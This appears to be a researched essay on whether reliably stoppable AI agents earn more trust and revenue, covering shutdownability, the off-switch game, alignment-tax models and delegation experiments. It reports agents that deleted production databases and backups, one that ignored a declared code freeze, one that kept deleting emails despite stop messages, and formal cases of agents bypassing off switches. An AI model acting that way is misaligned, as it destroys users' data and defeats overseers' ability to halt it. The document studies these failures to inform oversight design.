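# Do Reliably Stoppable AI Agents Earn More Trust and Commercial Value?

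## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. Firms use agents to write software, handle email and manage data, and an agent that needs less supervision saves them more work. It can also do more harm before anyone notices. Some people argue that making agents easy to stop therefore pays for itself, because customers who know they can stop an agent will give it more work and wider permissions, and the company that sells the agent (the vendor) will earn more. Others reply that users and firms choose agents that finish a task without pausing or asking. Part of this disagreement comes from confusing an agent that a person can stop with an agent that stops itself to ask.

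A software company may have to decide whether to give a coding agent write access to its production database, the live database that holds its customers' records. If the agent can only read the database, it can propose a change, but an engineer has to make it. With write access, the agent can restructure or delete the whole database overnight. Developers' tools do not normally have this kind of standing access. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, changes usually have to go through an approval gate, a change ticket or a colleague's review.

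In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with all its backups, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to the founder's account in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment (a separate copy for testing) when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem with an access token that was meant to have a narrow function but carried broad permissions. Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice the problem and press a stop button, so being able to stop an agent is valuable only when the damage takes longer than a person needs to react.

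Telling an agent to make no changes is no substitute for being able to stop it either. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by Replit when, by his account, it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a declared "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

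The company can make write access tolerable by requiring a person to approve every change, issuing a narrower credential, or keeping backups where the agent cannot reach them. It can also let the agent run and rely on being able to halt it. The commercial argument is that a company that trusts its ability to halt the agent will grant access it would otherwise refuse.

### What the terms mean

A stop control is any means by which a person can halt a running agent, such as a button, a typed message, a command that ends the process, or the withdrawal of a password. Some are much stronger than others, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, explains why. An agent consists of a model and a conventional program that runs it. When someone asks the model to send an email, the model only emits a request, and the program, which holds the email account,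 sends the email. Revoking the program's credential or cutting its connection therefore works whatever the model produces. A typed "stop" is weaker because, unless the program intercepts it, the message reaches the model as more text, and the halt then depends on how the model responds.

Shutdownability is the property of an agent that halts when someone tells it to and does nothing to prevent or cause the order. The definition comes from work on whether advanced AI systems would resist being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the leading version, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which has three conditions:

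- the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
- it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- it otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The competence condition excludes machines that are easy to stop only because they never do anything. The ban on an agent causing its own shutdown order is more contested. Thorstad drops it, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. There is a case for keeping the ban for commercial products, because nobody would pay for an agent that gets itself switched off whenever a task turns difficult, even if it is fairly safe.

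A stop control is something a person has, while shutdownability is a property of the agent, and either can exist without the other. An engineer may be able to kill the process of an agent that would have resisted if it could, and a perfectly obedient agent may be running on a machine that nobody can reach. A customer also wants an agent that halts only for the right people. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's.

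It can be unclear, too, what has to halt. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model the problem as a path with five points:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The agent makes an early decision (D₁). The human then asks for a shutdown or does not (H), the agent decides how to respond (D₂), the system shuts down or keeps running (S), and the human ends up better or worse off (U). Because D₁ comes before H, the model allows for an agent that influences the human's request. S counts as a shutdown only if any subagents, which are further agents started by the first, have also stopped. An agent could start subagents at D₁ that it cannot stop at D₂. If the database agent has passed half its work to such subagents, much of the work may continue after an engineer closes its window.

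The alignment tax is the extra time or money needed, or the performance lost, to make an AI system safe, compared with an unsafe equivalent. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that aligning an advanced AI adds significant development time, and to *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), a talk about ways to reduce what is lost by insisting on aligned systems. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists Yudkowsky's argument among its sources. LessWrong's wiki entry on the term describes a range from a maximum tax, where aligning the system destroys all its performance, to the best case of no tax, where there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system.

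A negative alignment tax would be better still. It is the case in which the safe version is worth more to its maker than the unsafe one, after all costs. If P(stop) is the vendor's profit from a reliably stoppable agent, and P(no stop) is the profit from an agent that is the same in every other way, then

tax = P(no stop) − P(stop)

and the commercial argument amounts to saying that this number is below zero.

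The phrase also has a more technical use. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post by the company AE Studio, uses it to mean that a system is more capable because of its alignment properties. One commenter objected that the tax probably can't go below zero, because a developer could use the same technique for capability alone and leave out the safety part. That objection is weaker against the commercial version, because a vendor can't remove the stop and keep customers' trust, at least if customers can tell that the stop is gone.

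### Stops, pauses and permission prompts

The database agent can be stopped in three ways. An engineer can halt it after seeing it alter the wrong table. The agent can stop itself to ask which of two date formats the company prefers, which is an agent-initiated pause. Or the product can hold a command until somebody clicks "approve", which is a permission prompt. The engineer can halt the agent at any moment and for any reason. An agent-initiated pause depends on the agent recognising that it needs something, and a permission prompt depends on rules written before the work began.

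In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Auto-approve is a setting that lets an agent act without a person approving each action. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, replaces the user's approval with an automated check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent looks for another route when an action is blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced the setting, acknowledged that users cannot start a large task and walk away if they have to approve every file change.

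An agent can work without consulting the user and still let the user stop it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. An observer, the user's role at the most autonomous level, hears nothing and can give no input, but still has an emergency off-switch. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already on the market, likewise lists approval requirements and emergency stops under separate headings.

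The distinction is harder to apply in some cases than in others. The easiest case is an agent that runs for hours without asking a question and halts at once when an engineer tells it to. It is fully stoppable and never pauses, so a user who hates interruptions could be delighted with it. However, someone has to be watching it. A permission prompt brings the user back to the screen, but a stop button doesn't help a user who is away. Users who switch off prompts may therefore get less out of their stop control, even if they value it as much as before.

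An agent might also ask for approval constantly but ignore a message telling it to stop. Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta. Yue had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval, which worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier conversation, and the instruction to wait was lost. Screenshots described by Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, show Yue objecting every minute from 6:00 to 6:03 pm, with growing urgency, while the agent kept deleting. It stopped only when Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes, as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* relates. Given the difference between a model and the program around it, one would expect killing the processes to work even though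 the typed messages had failed. The agent's requests for approval on the test inbox were not evidence that it would stop when told to.

An agent can stop on request and still cause harm by stopping. Suppose the company's agent is halfway through a migration, moving records from an old table structure to a new one, when an engineer halts it. It stops instantly, leaving some customers in the old table, some in the new one, and an application that can no longer read either properly. The agent fully meets Thornley's conditions. Carey and Everitt have a stricter standard, which they call shutdown instructability. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises it, the agent always shuts down on request, it makes sure that a shutdown command comes whenever carrying on would do more harm than good, and shutting down is never harmful. The migration agent fails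 the last condition. Similarly, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state".

Engineers in other fields faced this problem long ago. Perez points to machinery standards that distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, and to chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A database makes a controlled stop by undoing an incomplete batch of changes before it halts. Undoing changes takes time, though, and a misbehaving agent keeps running in the meantime. A company may well want both kinds of stop, which differ in how much they cost to build.

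In the last case, somebody successfully stops the agent, but only after it has emailed 4,000 customers the wrong invoice. Perez observes that instructions already sent and tasks already scheduled remain after a system is halted, and gives the example of a trading agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. A permission prompt would have let somebody prevent the harm, because it comes before the action. Prompts are therefore better for single steps that nobody can undo, and stops for harm that builds up slowly. The database company might sensibly let its agent make ordinary updates freely, with a person ready to halt it, but require approval before it deletes a table.

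Users can dislike pauses for approval without disliking stop controls. A user who turns on auto-approve has refused to keep answering questions. We can't infer from that choice whether the user would accept an agent that could not be halted, because nobody offered them one. Similarly, people who patiently approve every action have not shown that they would pay for a better stop control.

### The argument in four premises

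The commercial argument usually comes in a loose form. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, for instance, holds that safety constraints which look idealistic can turn out to be competitive advantages. For stoppable agents, the argument needs four premises:

1. Customers delegate more to agents they can halt. (To delegate is to hand an agent a task together with the permissions it needs.)
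2. Customers can tell which agents those are.
3. The vendor gains more from the property than it costs.
4. What customers pay for is shutdownability.

The premise about delegation is the most natural one to test. An experiment could give people the same agent and the same task, let only some of them halt it, and measure how much each group delegates. The premise gains support if people with a stop control grant wider permissions or entrust the agent with more valuable work. It loses support if the groups behave alike, or if people respond only to how often the agent succeeds. Where every user of a product has a stop button, usage records show how often people press it, but not what they would have delegated without it. Comparisons between firms could also mislead, because a firm careful enough to install a good stop control is probably also careful with permissions. Stop controls could then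 appear to go with less delegation even if they encourage it.

It matters whether customers can tell which agents will halt, because a stop button that works looks the same on a screen as one that does nothing. Even Yue, who works on AI professionally, was misled by a test inbox. Good evidence that buyers can tell would be firms trying to halt an agent during realistic work before they buy it, or independent test results that predict what happens on customers' own systems. Buyers relying on a demonstration or the vendor's word would be evidence against. If buyers cannot tell, a vendor that spends heavily on a reliable stop has no way to charge for it, and a rival whose button does nothing wins the same customers.

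The profit premise can fail even when customers care about whether an agent can be stopped and judge this accurately. Building a safe halt takes engineering work, and some designs for shutdownable agents may also reduce performance, which Thorstad calls a safety tax. In return, the vendor can count higher prices, heavier use and contracts it would otherwise have lost, but not everything the customer gains. A stop that saves a company's database may be worth a great deal to the company, but the vendor receives only the part that comes back through prices and renewals. Contracts won because of the stop would support the premise if they brought in more than the stop cost. The premise is in doubt if every vendor offers much the same control, so that none can charge extra for it, or if customers leave for a rival that is harder to halt but gets more done.

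A vendor could also profit from stop controls without selling shutdownability. The database company can end the process and revoke the credential from outside, whatever the model produces. If that satisfies customers, they are paying for good controls around the agent and have no particular reason to care whether it would resist. Evidence for the premise would be customers paying more for an agent that does not resist than for one that might, even when they can halt either from outside. If customers treat the two as the same product, that would count against the premise. The difference may hardly matter for a coding agent on a single company's server. It matters much more for an agent capable enough to get around the outside controls, because a person can then halt it only if it does not resist.

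## What a stop control is worth to a customer and a vendor

Whether a stop control pays for itself depends on how much it saves the customer and how much of that saving the vendor can collect. A small model makes both easier to work out. Its numbers are invented, so it can show how these quantities depend on each other but not how large they are in real firms.

### The customer's side

Suppose the database company is deciding whether to hand its agent a task. The task gains the company G if it goes well. With probability q it goes badly and the company loses L. On average, the task is worth

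(1 − q)G − qL

Now give the company a stop control. Somebody has to notice the trouble in time, which happens with probability d. The stop then has to work, which happens with probability r, and it saves only a share s of the loss, because some of the damage has already happened. The stop therefore removes a fraction d × r × s of the expected loss. Somebody also has to watch the agent, which costs m whether or not anything goes wrong. With a stop, the task is worth

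(1 − q)G − qL(1 − drs) − m

so the stop is worth having whenever qLdrs, the loss it prevents on average, is larger than m.

Let G = 100, q = 0.05, d = 0.8, r = 0.95, s = 0.9 and m = 10. If the company could lose 3,000, the task is worth −55 without a stop and 37.6 with one. A sensible company would use the agent only if it had a stop, so the vendor's sale depends on it. If the company could lose only 1,000, the stop raises the task's value from 45 to 69.2, but the company would have used the agent anyway.

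A version of the premise about delegation holds with the same numbers. Without a stop, the company should not give the agent any task on which it could lose more than 1,900. A stop raises that limit to about 5,380, so the company can grant permissions that would otherwise be too dangerous. When the possible loss is below about 290, watching the agent costs more than it saves, and the company should let it run unwatched.

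The stop's value depends heavily on d. If the possible loss is 3,000 but the company notices trouble in time only one time in ten, the task is worth about −52 with the stop, only slightly better than the −55 without it. The company still refuses, so the stop is worth nothing to it. PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds, was in roughly this position. With the other numbers unchanged, the company has to catch trouble about half the time before the stop changes its decision. One can measure how often people actually catch an agent's dangerous actions.

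*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who hand tasks to AI, treats catching errors as work that takes effort, so d and m rise together. Suppose the company could raise d from 0.8 to 0.9 by doubling what it spends on watching, from 10 to 20. It would come out 2.8 ahead if the possible loss is 3,000 but 5.7 behind if the possible loss is 1,000. Customers with more to lose should therefore watch more closely, and a stop is also worth the most to them.

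The model leaves out false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. People doing this can miss real trouble or see trouble that isn't there. If the company wrongly halts one in ten of the tasks that were going well, and loses the whole gain each time, it loses 9.5 per task on average, which is more than a third of what the stop was worth to the customer with 1,000 at risk.

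The share saved, s, can be close to zero even when someone reacts quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions.

Because d, r and s multiply, a weakness in one lowers the value of improving the others. Making the stop perfectly reliable, raising r from 0.95 to 1, is worth 5.4 to a customer who has 3,000 at risk and catches trouble 80% of the time, but only about 0.7 if that customer catches trouble 10% of the time. A customer who rarely looks at the screen has little reason to pay for a better stop. Even an attentive customer will pay only for the reliability they believe the stop has, and r is hard to check before buying.

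### What it costs to be asked

Suppose the agent also asks for permission 20 times during the task, and each interruption costs the company 2 in lost time and attention. The task is then worth 40 less to the company.

| Possible loss and chance of noticing | No stop | Stop | Stop and 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, d = 0.8 | 45 | 69.2 | 29.2 |
| 3,000, d = 0.8 | −55 | 37.6 | −2.4 |
| 3,000, d = 0.1 | −55 | −52.2 | −92.2 |

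In both cases where the stop produced a gain, the prompts cancel all of it. The customer with 1,000 at risk would be better off with no controls, and the customer with 3,000 at risk goes back to refusing.

This comparison is a bit unfair to prompts because the table leaves out any losses they prevent. With the stop in place, the customer with 1,000 at risk still expects to lose 15.8, so 20 prompts, which cost 40, would not be worthwhile even if they prevented all of that loss. The customer with 3,000 at risk still expects to lose 47.4, so 20 prompts would pay for themselves if they prevented about 85% of it. That seems unlikely, because someone approving a twentieth prompt may no longer be checking carefully. Two prompts, placed before irreversible steps, would cost only 4.

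*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) has a more general formula for this trade-off, which assigns a small cost to each step the agent takes alone, a larger cost to each step sent to a person, and a penalty to each error on an unchecked step. Letting the agent do more alone reduces the cost of sending steps to a person but increases the risk of penalties for unchecked errors. *Regulating AI Agents* likewise notes that oversight can undermine the agent's ability to work on its own, which is the main thing customers are buying. That is a good objection to 20 prompts but a weaker one to a stop control, which only requires someone to watch the agent.

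### The vendor's side

The vendor earns money from a stop only if it captures some of the customer's gain. Suppose 30% of customers have 3,000 at risk and 70% have 1,000 at risk. The first group would refuse an agent without a stop, so their starting point is zero rather than −55, and the stop gains them 37.6 per task. The second group gains 24.2, which makes the average gain 28.2.

If the vendor captures a fifth of this gain through higher prices and extra sales, it earns 5.6. If the stop also makes the agent perform slightly worse, and this costs the vendor 2 per task, the vendor still gains 3.6. The alignment tax is then −3.6, and the premise about profit holds. The premise would fail if the vendor captured less than about 7% of the gain.

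There are theoretical reasons to expect a vendor to capture well below the full value of a stop control. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build it into their products. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms then make their own safety investments and compete for consumers. In the main version, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest because firms will pay more for a safer model, but bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

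The same problem appears in the numbers above. A stop that costs the vendor 10 per task is worth building overall because it creates 28.2 in total gains, but a vendor that keeps only 5.6 of those gains will not build it. In Tsoy's model, the firms would collectively be willing to pay the provider to invest more in safety, but they don't achieve this by bargaining separately over fees. The model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice and excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that further safety investment does not make the AI less useful, so it leaves out the loss of performance that matters most for some shutdownable agents.

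A vendor also has to set prices without knowing what each customer would pay. In *Delegation and Oversight*, Caro-Burnett (2026) analyses a vendor that sells several versions of an AI product, each with a price, a limit on how much the AI may do alone, and a set of tools for guiding and overseeing it. Customers gain different amounts from delegating, and only they know how much. If the cheap version is too good, customers who would have bought the expensive one switch to the cheap one. To prevent this, the vendor has to charge them less than their full gain from the expensive version.

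Under some assumptions about how customers and AI reliability vary, Caro-Burnett proves that the most profitable product range gives customers who gain more from delegating both more autonomy and richer tools. This seems to favor stop controls, because a profit-seeking vendor would not make customers choose between autonomy and oversight. Real products partly fit this pattern. Across the 35 AI products and deployments that Caro-Burnett scored, the correlation between autonomy and richness of tools was 0.55, and among the 14 general commercial ones it was 0.90.

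This only weakly supports the commercial argument, though. Caro-Burnett chose the examples to illustrate variety and scored them with ChatGPT's help, and some of the tools, such as saved context and structured forms, are unrelated to stopping. In the model, richer tools add value by making the AI's work more accurate, and nobody halts an agent partway through a task.

The premium of 5.6 also assumes that rivals don't offer an equally good stop. If they all do, customers asked to pay extra for it can leave, so competition pushes the premium to zero. Customers then keep the whole 28.2, and the vendor still bears its cost of 2. A vendor that removed the stop would do worse, because customers with 3,000 at risk would not buy the agent at all, and customers with 1,000 at risk would go to a rival unless the vendor cut its price by more than 24.2. Each vendor therefore needs the stop to stay in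 the market, even though none earns anything extra from it.

In a competitive market, the profit premise depends on how many new customers, or new tasks from existing customers, a stop control brings in. Existing customers also benefit from the stop, but vendors don't get paid for that benefit. Suppose each vendor earns 10 per task before paying 2 for the stop. If no vendor offers one, only 70% of potential customers buy, and vendors earn an average of 7 per potential customer. If every vendor offers one, all potential customers buy, and vendors earn 8. The gain of 1 comes entirely from customers who would otherwise have refused. If those customers made up less than a fifth of the market, vendors as a group would earn more without stops.

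### The off-switch game

So far r has been a fixed number. That is reasonable when a conventional program around the model does the stopping. But an agent capable enough to interfere with its own off switch could change r by what it does, and a vendor would then need an agent that has no reason to interfere. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this would be so. Their game has a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, and it moves first. It can:

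1. act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the off switch, which gives U;
2. propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it, which gives U, or switches the robot off, which gives 0;
3. switch itself off, which gives 0.

The robot's goal is to get the person the highest payoff, but it is unsure what U is. The person knows. Suppose first that the person is rational, and so allows the action when U is at least zero and presses the switch when U is negative. If the robot acts at once, the person gets U even when U is terrible. If the robot waits, the person gets U when it is good and 0 when it would have been bad. On average,

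E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The robot gains by letting the person switch it off because the person's choice carries information that the robot lacks.

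*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

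The advantage shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the range runs from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so a very small change could alter the result.

Human error can remove a robot's reason to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is not a good judge of its driving. Adults make mistakes too. Neth supposes a small chance that Alice's answer does not reflect what she wants, perhaps because Rob mishears it or because Alice is fooling herself. For the confident Rob, an error rate above about 1.2% makes booking without asking the better choice. The same calculation gives a limit of about 31% for the less confident Rob. The more certain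 a robot is, the less human error it takes to make asking the worse choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a formula for this when the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π be the probability that the person allows the action, which depends on U, and let π′ be how quickly that probability rises as U rises. Let C be the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best move is

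Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow the action's true value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if it were switched off at random. The robot waits when the first term is larger. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any kind of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

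A robot is right to ignore a confused person if its own beliefs are reasonable. But people want an off switch largely because the robot might have been built wrongly, and Neth points out that getting its initial beliefs right is presumably as hard as getting its goals right. Carey had similarly required, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), that a system have an incentive to accept human redirection even if its code contains errors. A robot that is wrongly certain has no such incentive once it thinks the person might be mistaken.

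The result can also fail with a perfectly rational person if the robot has information the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The person observes whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant observes whether the code is old or modern. Running old code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. Running modern code gains 5 on version 2.0 but crashes version 1.0, for a loss of 5. All four combinations are equally likely.

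If the assistant always asks, the person does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff is 1.75. Always deferring therefore lowers the average payoff by 0.75, a small alignment tax, and a customer who cared only about results would choose the assistant that sometimes bypasses the off switch.

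That calculation assumes asking has no downside. Freedman and Gleave (2022) drop this assumption in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, pointing out that a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be annoying enough to be practically useless. The best robot would sometimes act on an uncertain guess without asking, though they note that it might still shut off if explicitly told to.

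In the game, an agent can respect the off switch only by proposing an action and waiting, as it would with an agent-initiated pause or a permission prompt. If it acts without asking, it bypasses the person. The game therefore leaves out the agent that the commercial argument is about, which works without asking but does not interfere with the switch. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the game to many rounds and add penalties for asking and overseeing, but they too rule out any human override when the agent chooses to act. Their results concern when an agent should ask, so a proof that asking too often is wasteful is not evidence against a stop control.

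Another approach does not rely on the agent's uncertainty. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate goals and weights deference to the person so heavily that success at the task can never outweigh it. In the one-round version, the agent waits for approval whenever it can, however badly the person judges. This removes the problem of the confident Rob but brings back the burden of being asked. Nayebi also proves that an agent can meet the conditions for being correctable and still leave the person worse off on average. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping. This matches the earlier point about d in the customer's model, because an r of 1 is little use to someone who isn't paying attention.

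Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a vendor who programs the robot for an unknown customer, knowing only how preferences vary across the customer base. The vendor can strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it less sure of what the customer wants than the evidence warrants. The robot then becomes worse at choosing what to propose and produces less value. They take this as evidence that a robot designed to accept being switched off will probably be worth less to its customers.

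For the profit premise, this is a reason to doubt that the performance loss will always be as small as 2. A vendor may have to accept this loss if it needs the agent itself to leave the switch alone, but can avoid it by stopping the agent from outside, by ending the process or revoking a credential, since that doesn't require making the agent less sure of anything. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a general-purpose agent has a great many.

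## Experiments on whether people delegate more when they keep control

In the numerical model, customers know what a stop would save them and act on it. Real customers might care less about a stop than they should, or want control even when it saves them nothing. In the most direct test so far, business users hardly cared whether an agent had a stop button, although people in an earlier part of the same study ranked human control above everything else.

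### A stop button

Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026) studied AI agent design at SAP, a business software company, in *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*. They drew up eight design principles from a design session with professionals, an expert review and published research. At a later workshop, 22 developers, software architects and other professionals ranked the principles in a survey. They put human control first, ahead of reliability and data privacy. Within human control, 95% prioritised having a person confirm critical decisions, and 86% prioritised being able to intervene, override the agent or disengage it.

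Paimann and colleagues then ran a conjoint experiment, which measures how much people value each feature of a product without asking them directly. Participants choose between two versions of a product that differ in several features. Because the features vary at random, researchers can use many of these choices to estimate how much each feature raises a version's chance of being picked, averaged over the other features.

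The versions here were screens of an agent helping a logistics employee load trucks. Some had a button to stop or pause the agent. Some showed only a loading indicator, while others listed the agent's tasks or gave full details of its reasoning, next steps and data sources. Some also had a warning for when the agent had low confidence in a recommendation, to remind users that they were accountable for the decision. The 107 participants, who all used AI at work, made 1,139 choices in total.

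| Feature added to the screen | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full details instead of a loading indicator | 37.8 | 31.9 to 41.9 |
| Warning about low-confidence recommendations | 22.5 | 15.9 to 28.2 |
| Stop or pause button | 5.1 | 0.0 to 10.1 |

The result for the button is borderline. If the button made no difference, an effect this large would still turn up about one time in twenty (p = 0.0502). The evidence got weaker when Paimann and colleagues corrected for testing several features at once, and when they left out the fastest and slowest tenth of responses. The other two effects survived both checks. The button may have added anywhere from nothing to 10 points, but it very likely mattered less than the details did.

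Paimann and colleagues suggest that respondents may not have understood what the button was for. Respondents also had nothing to stop, because the agent in the pictures they saw never loaded the wrong truck. The chance of trouble, q in the earlier model, was therefore effectively zero. People who had just watched an agent make an expensive mistake might have chosen differently.

The details may also have been popular partly because they make a stop more useful. Users need to understand what is happening before they can intervene, as Paimann and colleagues point out. In the model, details raise d, the chance of noticing trouble in time, and a stop is worth little when d is low. The button's 5.1 points are an average over all the screens, so we can't tell from them whether it was worth more on the screens with full details.

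Even a large effect would have supported the premise about delegation only indirectly, since respondents were choosing between screens. None of them gave the agent a harder task or wider permissions because it had a button, and none paid for a button.

A small survey about household robots suggests that an off switch may do little to make people feel in control. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four robots with the same on-off switch to 21 people at an American university. On a five-point scale of felt control, a robot the owner steered scored highest. A robot that worked by itself after the owner had taught it, and that the owner could take over with a controller, scored about 0.9 points lower. A robot that followed the manufacturer's program scored about 1.9 points below the steered one, and a robot steered by an outside professional about 2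 points below. People seemed to care more about who decided what the robot did than about being able to switch it off. In some of the tasks, though, the owner was away from home and couldn't have reached the switch.

### A veto or an adjustment

The idea that a little control makes people more willing to use an algorithm goes back to Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In 2015 they showed that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform humans. In 2018 they reported that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

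The 2018 result is good evidence that people like to have a say, but weaker evidence that they would hand over more work to an agent they could stop. Adjusting a forecast brings it closer to the person's own opinion before anyone has acted on it, whereas halting an agent leaves a job unfinished and perhaps some damage to repair.

Later experiments tested a veto, with mixed results. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each adviser either gave them the final say or decided for them, and each offered either better or worse results. In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an estimated return of 3% or 21%. In the second, they had a real £1 to invest, and those who picked an adviser that gave them the final say could press "BUY!" or "ABORT!". In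 the third, they imagined using a dating service that matched people with 75% or 95% accuracy. Each experiment had about 210 participants, who marked their preference on a seven-point scale. The table shows how many points each feature moved them towards the algorithm when the algorithm offered it.

| Decision | Final say for the user | Better results |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 0.5 | 2.4 |
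| Investing a real £1 | no significant effect | 2.0 |
| Dating, imagined | 1.7 | 1.3 |

People choosing an investment mostly chose the higher return, while people choosing a date cared slightly more about having the final say. Schaap and colleagues suggest this is because profit is clearly good and loss clearly bad, whereas a good match is harder to define and more personal. By that reasoning, a company would care mostly about results when an agent tidies its database, and more about control when the agent writes to its customers.

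The size of these effects depends on the options that Schaap and colleagues chose. The gap between returns of 3% and 21% is large, and a smaller one might have made the final say look more important. Participants also had little reason to want a veto because they could lose at most £1 of real money, whereas a company could lose its database.

People may also dislike delegating for reasons that being able to stop an AI does not address. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants had money at stake and could delegate decisions to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both would do better than they would, though they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers conclude that people may be reluctant to use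 algorithms more because they like to make their own decisions than because they distrust AI.

People who dislike giving up control may welcome an agent they can stop, which would support the commercial argument, but how much a stop button helps depends on why they dislike it. It would help if they mainly fear a bad outcome, and might help much less if they want to do the deciding, because the agent still makes the decisions until somebody presses the button. For example, a person who enjoys choosing job candidates would still be watching an agent choose them.

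In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp found that most people value having a choice even when it brings them no practical benefit, but that a substantial minority are averse to it. A vendor that makes every customer take part in the agent's decisions will therefore put some of them off. A stop control carries less of this risk because customers who don't want it can ignore it.

### Asking only about some actions

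Selective confirmation means an agent works by itself most of the time and asks only about certain actions. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 450 people in the US. Each participant had an agent that spoke for them in an online chat, either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. Beforehand, participants supplied three facts the agent could use and three they wanted to keep from the others in the chat. A third of the participants got an agent that had all six facts and included at least one of the secrets in its messages. The other agents had only the three shareable facts or no personal information.

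The agents also differed in how often they needed the participant's approval. Some needed it for every message, and others only when a separate AI check flagged a message as sensitive. The rest sent every message without approval, while the participant watched and could not intervene.

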